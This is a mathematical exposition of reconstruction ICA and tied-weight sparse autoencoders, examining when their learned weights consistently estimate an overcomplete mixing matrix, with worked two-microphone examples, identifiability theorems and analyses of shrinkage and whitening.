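# Reconstruction ICA and tied-weight sparse autoencoders as estimators of an overcomplete mixing matrix

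## Estimating a mixing matrix with more sources than measurements

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for taking apart measurements that are sums of several hidden signals. In the usual example, a few people talk at once at a cocktail party, and each of a few microphones records a weighted sum of all the voices. The analyst wants to find the weights, and if possible the voices, from the recordings alone. *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning* (Le, Karpenko and colleagues, 2011) proposed reconstruction ICA (RICA), which extends the method to more signals than measurements by replacing a hard constraint of ordinary ICA with the squared error of a small neural network that rebuilds its own input. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now train on images and on the internal activations of language models, are close relatives. Whether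 the trained weights of such a network estimate the true mixing weights, even with unlimited data, depends partly on the mixing model and partly on the training objective, which are easy to confuse.

### The model, with two microphones and three speakers

The model is linear and has no noise:

$$x = As.$$

Here $x$ is a vector of $n$ measurements, $s$ is a vector of $m$ hidden sources, and $A$, the mixing matrix, has $n$ rows and $m$ columns. Its $j$-th column $a_j$ is the direction in which source $j$ moves the data. The sources are random, mutually independent and non-Gaussian. The analyst observes $N$ samples of $x$ but not $A$ or $s$. When $m > n$, the model is overcomplete, and much of the literature calls $A$ a dictionary.

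Take two microphones and three speakers:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1 = s_1 + s_3, \qquad x_2 = s_2 + s_3.$$

Every sample lies on the diagonal through $(1,1)$ when only speaker 3 talks, and on the horizontal axis when only speaker 1 talks. If the sources are sparse, meaning that each is usually close to zero and occasionally large, most of the large samples come from one speaker at a time. A scatter plot of the recordings then shows three lines through the origin, one for each column of $A$. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) shows the version with two sharply peaked sources, where the lines form an X. Distributions with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian of equal variance are called super-Gaussian, and the Laplace distribution is the standard example. Gaussian sources produce an elliptical cloud without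 these lines.

The directions of largest variance need not be columns of $A$. If the sources have unit variance, the covariance of $x$ is $AA^\top$, which here has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Its principal axes are $(1,1)$, which is a column of $A$, and $(1,-1)$, which is not. ICA methods use the covariance to whiten the data as a first step. They multiply $x$ by $(AA^\top)^{-1/2}$, after which the covariance is the identity and the new mixing matrix satisfies $AA^\top = I$. In the square case, $m = n$, this makes $A$ orthogonal, so only a rotation remains to be found. Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, point out that whitening is still possible when $m > n$, but it gives $A$ only orthonormal rows, because a matrix with more columns than rows cannot have orthonormal columns. In the example, whitening turns the columns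 into roughly $(0.79, -0.21)$, $(-0.21, 0.79)$ and $(0.58, 0.58)$, which have equal length and span lines 60 degrees apart.

For the square case there is a clean way to find the rotation. A sum of independent variables is, loosely, closer to Gaussian than its parts, so the projections of $x$ that are furthest from Gaussian are the sources themselves. Livezey, Bujan and Sommer (2016), in *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference*, write the same idea as a likelihood. With an unmixing matrix $W$ whose rows are $w_j^\top$, one minimises

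$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(w_j^\top x_i) - N\log|\det W|,$$

where $g$ is the negative log density of a source, usually a smoothed absolute value such as $\log\cosh$. The determinant keeps two rows from converging on the same source, since it would then be zero and the cost infinite. On whitened data the constraint $WW^\top = I$ does the same job. With $m > n$ the matrix $W$ is no longer square, has no determinant and cannot satisfy the constraint, so some other term has to keep the features apart.

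RICA's reconstruction term comes from an autoencoder with tied weights. An autoencoder is a network that maps its input to a code and then maps the code back to an approximation of the input. With tied weights, the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, so a linear autoencoder encodes $x$ as $Wx$ and reconstructs it as $W^\top W x$. In the square whitened case, tying the weights does not rule out the correct solution, because the correct $W$ is orthogonal and its transpose is $A$. The practice of using $W^\top$ as an estimate of $A$ carries over to the overcomplete case, where it needs a new justification.

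### What the data can determine

Some features of $A$ are out of reach for every method. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, writes out why. For any permutation matrix $P$ and any invertible diagonal matrix $\Lambda$,

$$As = (AP\Lambda)(\Lambda^{-1}P^{-1}s),$$

and the new sources on the right are as independent as the old ones. Double the third column and halve the third speaker's voice, and the recordings do not change. The order, sign and scale of the columns are therefore a matter of convention (unit-variance sources, say, or columns of unit length), and "the true $A$" below always means $A$ up to these.

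A model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of the data. ICA needs only a relaxed form, in which parameter values that produce the same distribution may differ by the order and scale of the sources. Gaussian sources fail even this relaxed condition. If $s$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians, then $Qs$ has the same distribution as $s$ for every rotation $Q$, so the mixing matrices $A$ and $AQ$ produce the same data distribution.

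For a square invertible $A$, the model is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. This has been known since Comon's work of 1994, and in essence since the 1950s. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof of the positive part for sources with smooth densities. If $A$ and $B$ both explain the same whitened data, both are orthogonal, so the sources under $B$ are the sources under $A$ rotated by $M = B^\top A$. The second derivatives of the log density of the rotated sources form the matrix $MDM^\top$, where $D$ is diagonal and its entries are the second derivatives $(\log p_i)''$ of the original sources' log densities. Since the rotated sources are also independent, $MDM^\top$ must be diagonal at every point. The second derivative is constant for a Gaussian source but varies from point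 to point for a non-Gaussian one, so if at most one source is Gaussian, there is a point at which all the entries of $D$ differ. A diagonal matrix with distinct entries has only the coordinate axes as eigenvectors, so $M can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. If two sources are Gaussian, their entries in $D$ are equal constants, and any rotation in the plane of those two sources fits the data equally well.

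When there are more sources than measurements and no source is Gaussian, the mixing matrix is identifiable if and only if no two of its columns are parallel. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, credit this theorem to Eriksson and Koivunen. The condition is necessary because two sources with parallel columns can be merged into one without changing the data. The theorem places no limit on $m$, so two microphones are enough, in principle, to identify the mixing matrix for any finite number of non-Gaussian voices. The matrix above, for example, is identifiable if all three speakers have Laplace-distributed signals.

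If one source is Gaussian, a mixing matrix with no parallel columns may not be identifiable. Wang and Seigal's definition of identifiability considers only alternative explanations of the measurements with no more sources than the original and the same number of Gaussian sources. Under this definition, they showed that a matrix with columns $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, no two of them parallel, is identifiable for every choice of sources with at most one Gaussian if and only if every matrix of the form $bb^\top$ in the linear span of $a_1a_1^\top, \ldots, a_ma_m^\top$ has $b$ parallel to some $a_j$.

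Only products of two columns appear, even though ICA relies on statistics beyond the covariance, because of how a Gaussian source affects the cumulants. These are a series of statistics of which the covariance is the second, and for a Gaussian all the higher ones are zero. The higher cumulants therefore determine the columns of the non-Gaussian sources, while the Gaussian source contributes only to the covariance, where its $a_ja_j^\top$ is added to the terms from the other sources.

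The three-speaker matrix fails the condition, and Wang and Seigal use it as their example. With $b = (1,2)$,

$$bb^\top = -a_1a_1^\top + 2a_2a_2^\top + 2a_3a_3^\top.$$

The failure is easy to exhibit. Let $e_1, e_2$ be exponential variables and $g_1, g_2$ standard Gaussians, all independent. Give the three speakers the signals $e_1$, $e_2 - g_1 + g_2$ and $g_1 + g_2$, which are independent because the sum and the difference of two such Gaussians are. The microphones then record $e_1 + g_1 + g_2$ and $e_2 + 2g_2$. But the signals $e_1 + g_1$, $e_2$ and $g_2$ give precisely the same recordings if the third column is $(1,2)$ instead of $(1,1)$. No quantity of data can decide between the two. (The damage stays with the Gaussian source; the other two columns agree in both versions.)

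A generic matrix $A$, meaning any outside a negligible set of exceptions, meets the condition and is identifiable with one Gaussian source when the number of sources $m$ is at most $n(n-1)/2$, where $n$ is the number of measurements. Ten measurements therefore allow up to 45 sources. A generic $A$ is also identifiable when $n=2, m=2$ and when $n=3, m=4$. It is never identifiable when $m > n(n-1)/2 + 1$. When $m = n(n-1)/2 + 1$ and $n \geq 4$, it is not identifiable if $n$ leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4. If the remainder is 2 or 3, a random matrix has a positive probability of being identifiable and a positive probability of not being identifiable.

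These theorems concern identifiability, which Hyvärinen and colleagues stress is a property of the model and not of any particular estimation method. If the model is identifiable, the distribution of the data contains enough information to determine $A$, and some procedure could in principle extract it. Wang and Seigal build one such procedure from the fourth cumulant and the covariance. Podosinnikova and colleagues build another from the curvature of the cumulant generating function. They prove that their optimisation step recovers a column with high probability when $m < (2-\varepsilon)\,n\log n$ and the columns are random directions, and conjecture that it works up to about $n^2/4$. So even for a method designed around the identifiability argument, recovery is proven only for numbers of sources well below the limit of identifiability. The argument provides no guarantee for a loss that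 adds a sparsity penalty to a reconstruction error, which was not designed around it.

### Knowing the matrix is not knowing the sources

Knowing the true $A$ is enough to recover the sources in the square case, where $s = A^{-1}x$, but not in the overcomplete case. If speakers 1 and 2 each emit 1 and speaker 3 emits $-1$, both microphones record zero. Adding any multiple of $(1,1,-1)$ to $s$ therefore leaves $x$ unchanged, so no linear map can recover $s$ from $x$. Wang and Seigal note that when sources outnumber measurements, the matrix may still be recoverable even when the sources are not.

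What does a tied linear encoder compute, then, if its weights are exactly right? With $W = A^\top$,

$$Wx = A^\top A\,s.$$

This is an $m$ by $m$ matrix of rank at most $n$ applied to the sources. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of the columns and its off-diagonal entries are their inner products, so each feature responds to its own source and also, as crosstalk, to every source whose column is not perpendicular to its own. For the whitened example,

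$$A^\top A = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If speaker 1 alone is active, with $s_1 = 3$, the features are $2$, $-1$ and $1$. A sparsity penalty on $Wx$ applies to these values, not to the true sources $3, 0, 0$. The reconstruction is still perfect, because $W^\top W x = AA^\top x = x$ on whitened data, so zero reconstruction error is not evidence that the features match the sources.

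The usual measure of the worst crosstalk is the coherence of the dictionary. For columns scaled to unit length, Livezey and colleagues define it as the largest absolute off-diagonal entry of $A^\top A$, which is the largest absolute cosine between two different columns. A value of 1 means a duplicated column, and zero is impossible when $m > n$. Coherence also depends on the coordinates. In the example, it is about 0.71 on the raw recordings and 0.5 after whitening. Coherence bounds only the leakage from one source to one feature. If $k$ sources are active at once, their contributions to an inactive feature can total as much as $k$ times the coherence, in units of the largest source. A non-linear encoder can remove this leakage with a threshold when $k$ and the coherence are both small enough, which is the main reason to prefer it to a linear encoder.

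### Consistency, and some results that resemble it

Let $\ell(W; x)$ be the loss of an autoencoder on one sample. Training minimises the average of $\ell$ over $N$ samples. The population objective is the average over the true distribution of the data,

$$L(W) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\ell(W; x)],$$

which is what the training loss becomes with unlimited samples. The estimator is consistent if the learned $W^\top$ converges to the true $A$ as $N$ grows while $n$ and $m$ stay fixed. Under ordinary regularity conditions (weights confined to a bounded set, a continuous loss, sample averages that converge uniformly) the minimisers of the training loss approach those of $L$. Consistency then turns on whether $L$ has its global minimum at the true $A$ and nowhere else. With tied weights the loss itself sets the length of the rows of $W$, so the fair comparison is between directions.

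Minimizing $L$ can fail to recover $A$ in two ways. The minimum may lie at a different matrix, in which case more data only give a more precise estimate of the wrong matrix. This happens with principal component analysis in the example above, where one of the directions it converges to, $(1,-1)$, is not a column of $A$. Or several matrices, including the true one, may tie for the minimum, so minimizing $L$ does not single out the true one. Identifiability is necessary for consistency, because two matrices that generate the same data also generate the same $L$, but it is far from sufficient. Consistency in this sense also assumes that training finds the global minimum, which is a separate difficulty.

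Theorems about autoencoders and dictionaries often prove a weaker but similar-sounding claim, such as that $A$ lies at or near a critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, consider data of the form $x = As$ with sparse $s$, and the squared loss of an autoencoder with one layer of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs and set negative ones to zero. They prove that the norm of the expected gradient becomes negligible throughout a small neighbourhood of $A$. The result concerns the population objective, so it does not involve sampling error. But gradients also vanish at saddle points, maxima and poor local minima. The bound also covers every point in the neighbourhood, so it does not distinguish $A$ from nearby matrices. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) calls all of these points,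 including $A$, asymptotic critical points.

*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) proves a stronger kind of theorem, which describes the course of training. If gradient descent starts near the true matrix $A$ and the columns are rescaled to unit length after each step, it converges at a geometric rate to a small neighbourhood of $A$. For ReLU units, the biases must be chosen carefully, because the code needs non-zero biases but large ones can interfere with the descent. The theorem rules out the possibility that $A$ is a saddle point from which training moves away. It does not establish whether some distant $W$ has a lower loss, and a random start is not guaranteed to be close enough to $A$ for the theorem to apply. The radius of the neighbourhood also need not shrink as the number of samples grows.

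The last substitution is in the limit. In the theorem of Rangamani and colleagues, the gradient becomes negligible as $m$, the dimension of the sparse code, goes to infinity and the number of active sources grows as a power of $m$. Consistency holds $m$ fixed and sends $N$ to infinity. An analyst with a particular microphone array or network layer has one value of $n$ and one of $m$, and for those values a bound of this kind is a fixed number that more data cannot reduce. The bias could therefore shrink as the problems grow larger while the estimator remained inconsistent for each of them.

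## How reconstruction ICA is derived, and when it equals ordinary ICA

### From a likelihood to a constraint

With as many sources as measurements, each sample $x$ comes from exactly one source vector. If $W = A^{-1}$, that vector is $Wx$, and a change of variables gives the density of the data:

$$p(x) = |\det W| \prod_{j} p_j(w_j^\top x).$$

The determinant corrects for the factor by which $W$ stretches volume. Its average negative logarithm is the ICA objective already given, in population form:

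$$L(W) = \mathbb{E}\sum_j g(w_j^\top x) - \log|\det W|.$$

Besides keeping the rows apart, the determinant stops the penalty $g$, which is smallest at zero, from shrinking $W$ to nothing. Setting the gradient to zero shows where the two terms balance. With $y = Wx$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,g'(y)\,y^\top] = I.$$

The diagonal entries fix the length of each row. The off-diagonal entries require $\mathbb{E}[g'(y_i)y_j] = 0$ for every pair of different outputs, which independent outputs with zero mean satisfy for any $g$. The true unmixing matrix, suitably scaled, is therefore a critical point even when $g$ is not quite the negative log density of the sources. With a badly chosen $g$, however, it can be a saddle point or a maximum instead of a minimum.

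On whitened data the outputs have covariance $WW^\top$. The sources are uncorrelated with unit variance, so $W$ must satisfy $WW^\top = I$. Every square matrix that satisfies this constraint has determinant 1 or $-1$, so $\log|\det W|$ is zero and only the sparsity penalty is left to minimise. The standard algorithm, as Le and colleagues describe it, takes a gradient step and then restores the constraint by replacing $W$ with $(WW^\top)^{-1/2}W$.

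When $m > n$, the $m$ by $m$ matrix $WW^\top$ has rank at most $n$, so no $W$ can satisfy the constraint and $(WW^\top)^{-1/2}$ does not exist. The derivation of the likelihood fails one step earlier, at the change of variables, because many source vectors produce the same $x$.

### Two extensions that keep a probability model

One repair is to keep the model $x = As$ and add up the probability of every source vector that could have produced $x$. For the two microphones and three speakers of the earlier example, the source vectors that fit a recording $(x_1, x_2)$ are $(x_1 - t,\; x_2 - t,\; t)$ for any number $t$, so

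$$p(x_1, x_2) = \int p_1(x_1 - t)\,p_2(x_2 - t)\,p_3(t)\,dt.$$

In general the integral has $m - n$ dimensions and must be evaluated for every sample and every candidate $A$. *Energy-Based Models for Sparse Overcomplete Representations* (Teh, Welling and colleagues, 2003) reviews ways to avoid this computation. Lewicki and Sejnowski (2000) put a Gaussian around the most probable source vector and integrated that instead. They pointed out that when the sources have Laplace distributions, the most probable vector can be found by linear programming, for which fast solvers exist. In the example, this means minimising $|x_1 - t| + |x_2 - t| + |t|$ over $t$, and the minimum is at the median of $x_1$, $x_2$ and 0. A recording of $(3, 2)$ gives $t = 2$ and sources $(1, 0, 2)$.

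Maximum likelihood would consistently estimate any identifiable $A$ if the integral were computed exactly with the correct source densities (under the usual regularity conditions), because the true distribution maximizes the expected log-likelihood. This guarantee no longer holds under the Gaussian approximation.

Teh and colleagues themselves took the other route, which starts from the encoder and not from the sources. They define a density directly in terms of the outputs of $m$ linear filters:

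$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z(W)}\exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(w_j^\top x)\Big), \qquad Z(W) = \int \exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(w_j^\top x)\Big)\,dx.$$

This is an energy-based model, in which the sum is the energy and low energy means high probability. The normaliser $Z$ prevents collapse, since it becomes infinite at $W = 0$. When $m = n$ and $e^{-g}$ is a proper density, $Z = 1/|\det W|$ and the model is ordinary ICA. When $m > n$, $Z$ has no formula. Teh and colleagues trained the filters by contrastive divergence, which runs a random simulation of the model for a few steps from each data point and adjusts $W$ until the simulated points stop drifting away from the data. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

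Score matching, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, removes $Z$ altogether. It compares the gradients of the log densities with respect to $x$, called scores, in place of the densities. The score of the model is

$$\psi(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x) = -W^\top g'(Wx),$$

and $Z$ has dropped out because it does not depend on $x$. The aim is to minimise half the expected squared distance between $\psi$ and the score of the data. The score of the data is unknown, but integration by parts turns the term that contains it into a derivative of $\psi$, which leaves, up to a constant,

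$$J(W) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\,\|W^\top g'(Wx)\|^2 - \sum_j \|w_j\|^2\, g''(w_j^\top x)\Big].$$

$J$ is an average over samples. If the data come from the energy-based model, the true density minimizes $J$. Le and colleagues object that the second derivatives take a lot of computation and become awkward in models with several layers.

But the true density of an energy-based model is not the density of an overcomplete mixture. Teh and colleagues choose not to call their model's outputs sources, and they note that it cannot recover more sound sources than there are sensors. Suppose two microphones record three independent speakers. Any three filters applied to the two recordings are linearly dependent, so two of the outputs determine the third, and the outputs cannot be the three speakers' independent signals.

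The filters also point in different directions from the columns of $A$. Take three filters of equal length, 60 degrees apart like the whitened columns of the example, with $g(u) = |u|$. At unit distance from the origin, the energy is 2 along a filter and about 1.73 perpendicular to one (in units of the filters' length), so the model's probability density is highest perpendicular to its filters. Sparse data are densest along the columns. Rotating the three filters together does not change $Z$, and the best fit has each filter perpendicular to one column and 30 degrees from the nearest column. This discrepancy does not appear in the square whitened case, because when two columns are perpendicular, a filter perpendicular to one points along the other. So even a perfect fit of this model to unlimited mixture data would give $W$ rather than $A$, and $W^\top$ would be a poor approximation to $A$.

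### The reconstruction cost and the two lemmas

RICA gives up the density. There was some precedent: Hyvärinen and Inki, whose 2002 work Teh and colleagues also review, argued that the determinant mainly encourages the columns of $A$ to be orthogonal, and replaced it with a prior on $A$ that does the same and still makes sense when $m > n$. Livezey and colleagues describe a whole class of such methods as inspired by maximum likelihood. They keep the sparse penalty of complete ICA, add some cost that holds the features apart, and are distinct from score matching. In RICA the added cost is the reconstruction error of a tied linear autoencoder:

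$$L(W) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|W^\top W x - x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(w_j^\top x),$$

with the same $g$ as in ordinary ICA.

The formula that Le and colleagues print differs from this in one respect that matters for consistency. They average the reconstruction error over the $N$ samples but sum the sparsity penalty over them:

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|W^\top W x_i - x_i\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(w_j^\top x_i).$$

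With $\lambda$ fixed, the second term, the penalty, grows in proportion to $N$ while the first approaches a constant, so the best $W$ tends to zero as $N$ grows. The printed $\lambda$ must therefore grow in proportion to $N$ for the limit to be nontrivial. *Kernel Reconstruction ICA for Sparse Representation* (Xiao, Zhu and Zhao, 2013) averages both terms, as does the $L(W)$ above. From here on, $\lambda$ is the weight in $L(W)$, which is the printed weight divided by $N$.

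Two lemmas connect the reconstruction error to the old constraint. The first says that on whitened data

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W^\top W x - x\|^2 = \|W^\top W - I_n\|_F^2,$$

where the squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Xiao and colleagues write out the proof for a variant of RICA, and it carries over directly. Let $M = W^\top W - I_n$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Mx\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(M^\top M\,xx^\top) = \mathrm{tr}\big(M^\top M\;\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\big) = \mathrm{tr}(M^\top M) = \|M\|_F^2,$$

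where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the third step uses $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = I$.

The second lemma exchanges the columns of $W$ for its rows. Expanding both squares gives

$$\|W^\top W - I_n\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(W^\top W W^\top W) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top W) + n,$$
$$\|WW^\top - I_m\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(WW^\top WW^\top) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(WW^\top) + m.$$

The traces are equal in pairs because $\mathrm{tr}(AB) = \mathrm{tr}(BA)$ for any matrices of matching shape, so the row cost equals the column cost plus $m - n$, and minimising one minimises the other. We can check this on the whitened three-speaker matrix by setting $W = A^\top$. The column cost is zero because $AA^\top = I$. The nine entries of $A^\top A - I$ are each $\tfrac13$ or $-\tfrac13$, so the row cost is 1, which equals $m - n = 3 - 2$.

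The lemmas also show that, on whitened data, the reconstruction error depends only on $W^\top W$. Multiplying $W$ on the left by any $m$ by $m$ orthogonal matrix leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged, so all the information about which rotation is correct must come from the sparsity penalty. The reconstruction error does not use the non-Gaussianity of the data. In fact, fitting the energy-based model by score matching with the Gaussian energy $g(u) = u^2/2$ gives, on whitened data, the objective $J = \tfrac12\|W^\top W - I_n\|_F^2 - \tfrac{n}{2}$, which is half of RICA's reconstruction error minus a constant.

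A comparison with the determinant makes the loss of the likelihood concrete. Let $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_n$ be the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches space along $n$ perpendicular directions. For square $W$ and whitened data, ICA and RICA hold the features apart with

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\sigma_i^2 - 1)^2$$

respectively. The first becomes infinite when any $\sigma_i$ reaches zero. The second charges at most $\lambda$ for each collapsed direction, so a strong enough penalty can pay the price. And only the first is the logarithm of a normaliser, which is what gives maximum likelihood its minimum at the truth. With RICA, that minimum has to be established separately for each case.

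### When the objectives coincide

Le and colleagues list exact conditions under which RICA reduces to each of several related methods. It reduces to ordinary ICA when the data are whitened, $m$ is at most $n$, and $\lambda$ goes to infinity. In that limit, the penalty for any departure from $WW^\top = I_m$ grows without bound, so the soft penalty becomes the hard constraint. This equivalence means that RICA shares ICA's weaknesses. For example, when sources are flatter than a Gaussian, such as uniform ones, the usual sparsity penalty is lower for equal mixtures of two sources than for the sources themselves, in RICA as in ICA.

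For $m > n$ the lemmas remain true, but there is no ICA problem for RICA to be equivalent to. As $\lambda$ grows, RICA approaches the constraint $W^\top W = I_n$, which requires the $n$ columns of $W$ to be orthonormal but not the $m$ features in its rows. Features that satisfy this constraint form a Parseval frame, meaning that $\sum_j (w_j^\top x)^2 = \|x\|^2$ for every $x$. *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (2014) makes the same observation about tied-weight autoencoders in general. The Parseval condition is looser than requiring orthonormal features. A 2 by 2 matrix with orthonormal rows has one degree of freedom, while a 3 by 2 matrix whose rows form a Parseval frame has three, and some of the permitted frames contain zero or duplicated features.

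Sparse autoencoders usually pass the code through a non-linear function and add biases:

$$\hat{x} = \sigma\big(W^\top\sigma(Wx + b) + c\big).$$

RICA is the special case of a tied-weight sparse autoencoder in which the activation function $\sigma$ is linear, there are no biases $b$ and $c$, and the sparsity penalty is the smooth absolute value. Requiring $\sigma$ to be linear is a serious restriction, because a linear activation cannot use a threshold to suppress crosstalk.

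Sparse coding has no encoder. It searches for a separate code $z_i$ for each sample, minimising

$$\lambda\,\|W^\top z_i - x_i\|^2 + \sum_j g(z_{ij})$$

over both the codes and the dictionary, with a limit on the length of each $w_j$. The limit is necessary because otherwise one could make the dictionary longer and the codes smaller at no cost. RICA follows if one drops the limit and forces every code to be $z_i = Wx_i$. Tied weights make the limit less necessary, because a longer $w_j$ then also gives a larger code.

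The two methods are equivalent under this condition only in a limited sense, because they can assign different codes to the same data. Suppose the dictionary is the true one in the whitened example and speaker 1 alone emits 3. Sparse coding can use the code $(3, 0, 0)$, which reconstructs $x$ perfectly with a total absolute value of 3. RICA must use the code $(2, -1, 1)$ found earlier, whose total is 4. The true dictionary therefore has a larger sparsity penalty under RICA, and the two objectives may be minimised by different matrices. In the square whitened case with large $\lambda$, the difference disappears because $W$ is orthogonal and $Wx$ is the only code that reconstructs $x$.

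### Finite λ on whitened data

In practice $\lambda$ is finite, and the first effect is shrinkage. Take $m = n$, whitened data, $g(u) = |u|$, and a matrix $W = cU$ with $U$ orthogonal. At the correct rotation, $U = A^\top$, each output is $c\,s_j$. If every source has the same mean absolute value $\mu = \mathbb{E}|s_j|$, the loss per source is

$$f(c) = \lambda(c^2 - 1)^2 + c\mu.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $4\lambda c(1 - c^2) = \mu$. A Laplace source with unit variance has $\mu \approx 0.7$, and with $\lambda = 1$ the solution near 1 is $c \approx 0.90$. The learned features are then about 10 per cent too short, and the reconstruction $W^\top Wx = c^2x$ is about 20 per cent too small. With $\lambda = 10$, the features are less than 1 per cent too short. More data would not remove this error, because the calculation already uses the population objective.

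The bias affects the scale and not the direction. Within this family that is immediate, because $\mathbb{E}|c\,u^\top x| = c\,\mathbb{E}|u^\top x|$, so the best rotation is the same for every $c$. But $W$ need not be a scaled rotation, and some uneven matrix might do better. For Laplace sources one can rule this out. Write each row as $w_j = r_ju_j$, with length $r_j$ and unit direction $u_j$. Since $m = n$, the second lemma lets us use the row cost, and dropping its off-diagonal entries gives

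$$\|WW^\top - I\|_F^2 \;\geq\; \sum_j (r_j^2 - 1)^2,$$

with equality when the rows are perpendicular.

The sparsity term has a lower bound too. A Laplace variable is a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent random scale, say $\sqrt{v_i}$ for source $i$. With $b = A^\top u_j$, which also has unit length, the output $u_j^\top x = \sum_i b_is_i$ is Gaussian once the scales are given, with variance $\sum_i b_i^2v_i$. Its mean absolute value is proportional to the square root of that variance, and because the square root is concave,

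$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i b_i^2 v_i} \;\geq\; \sum_i b_i^2\sqrt{v_i}.$$

Averaging over the scales gives $\mathbb{E}|u_j^\top x| \geq \mu$, with equality only when $u_j$ is a column of $A$ up to sign. The loss is therefore at least $\sum_j f(r_j)$, and $W = cA^\top$ attains the lower bound with the best $c$. So in the complete whitened case with Laplace sources, RICA's global minimum lies at the true directions for any $\lambda$ large enough to avoid collapse. The argument also works for $\log\cosh$, since $\log\cosh u$ is also a concave function of $u^2$, though the amount of shrinkage changes.

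The best matrix is $W = 0$ when $f(0) = \lambda$ is lower than $f$ at the positive solution. This collapse happens for $\lambda$ below about $0.92\mu$, or 0.64 when $\mu = 0.7$. Because the printed formula averages its terms unequally, its threshold is $0.64N$, which is nearly 13,000 for the 20,000 image patches that Le and colleagues used in one of their experiments.

The units of the data also matter. Multiplying every measurement by 10 multiplies the reconstruction error at a given $W$ by 100 but the absolute-value penalty by only 10, which has the same effect as increasing $\lambda$ tenfold. In *σ-PCA*, Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) therefore suggest making the weight of the sparsity term proportional to the standard deviation of the input. They also find that RICA leaves its features shorter than unit length (their constant differs from the one above because they omit a factor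 of two from the gradient of the squared error).

### Without whitening, even the complete case fails

If the data have covariance $C$ instead of the identity, the proof of the first lemma stops one step earlier, at

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W^\top Wx - x\|^2 = \|(W^\top W - I)\,C^{1/2}\|_F^2.$$

*(Yet) Another Theoretical Model of Thinking* (2015) gives an equivalent form in terms of the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $C$, and credits it to Le and colleagues. Errors count more along directions of larger variance, but this weighting stops mattering as $\lambda$ grows. For any invertible $C$, the cost is zero only if $W^\top W = I$, so when $m = n$ a large $\lambda$ forces $W$ to be orthogonal regardless of the data. If the columns of $A$ are not perpendicular, the columns of an orthogonal $W^\top$ cannot all point along them.

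A small example shows how large the error can be. Let two speakers with Laplace signals of equal scale reach two microphones through

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so that the columns point at 0 and 45 degrees. With very large $\lambda$, RICA chooses the pair of perpendicular directions that minimises the total mean absolute output. For Laplace variables of scale 1 and non-negative $a$ and $b$,

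$$\mathbb{E}|a s_1 + b s_2| = \frac{a^2 + ab + b^2}{a + b},$$

and by symmetry the signs of $a$ and $b$ do not matter. Evaluating the total for every rotation puts the minimum at about 38 degrees. One learned feature then lies 7 degrees from the second column, and its partner, at $-52$ degrees, lies 52 degrees from the first. With unlimited data the estimate converges to these directions, so the estimator is inconsistent even though $m = n$ and ordinary ICA solves the problem. Reading $W$ as an estimate of $A^{-1}$ is no better, because the rows of $A^{-1}$ are not perpendicular here either.

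Whitening the data first fixes this. The whitened mixing matrix $C^{-1/2}A$ is orthogonal, so RICA with a suitable $\lambda$ finds its columns up to a common scale, and multiplying the result by $C^{1/2}$ recovers the directions of the columns of $A$. Le and colleagues present tolerance of unwhitened data as one of RICA's main advantages. Their evidence is that RICA learns cleaner-looking image features than ICA does on raw or roughly whitened patches. This is compatible with the calculation above, because a feature can look clean and still be many degrees from the column it should estimate.

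Kanavati and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by arguing that RICA is a form of nonlinear principal component analysis. This older method trains a tied autoencoder with a squashing function $h$, such as $\tanh$, on the loss $\mathbb{E}\|x - W^\top h(Wx)\|^2$. When $W$ is orthogonal, this loss equals $\mathbb{E}\|y - h(y)\|^2$ with $y = Wx$, which depends on the shape of the outputs' distribution and can therefore single out a rotation. The absolute-value penalty in RICA adds a similar term to the gradient, and the tied reconstruction error keeps the features orthogonal.

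Any square unmixing matrix is the product of a rotation, a rescaling along the axes and a second rotation. Whitening supplies the first rotation and the rescaling, and nonlinear PCA or RICA can then supply the second rotation. If the data are not whitened, either method must replace all three factors with a single rotation.

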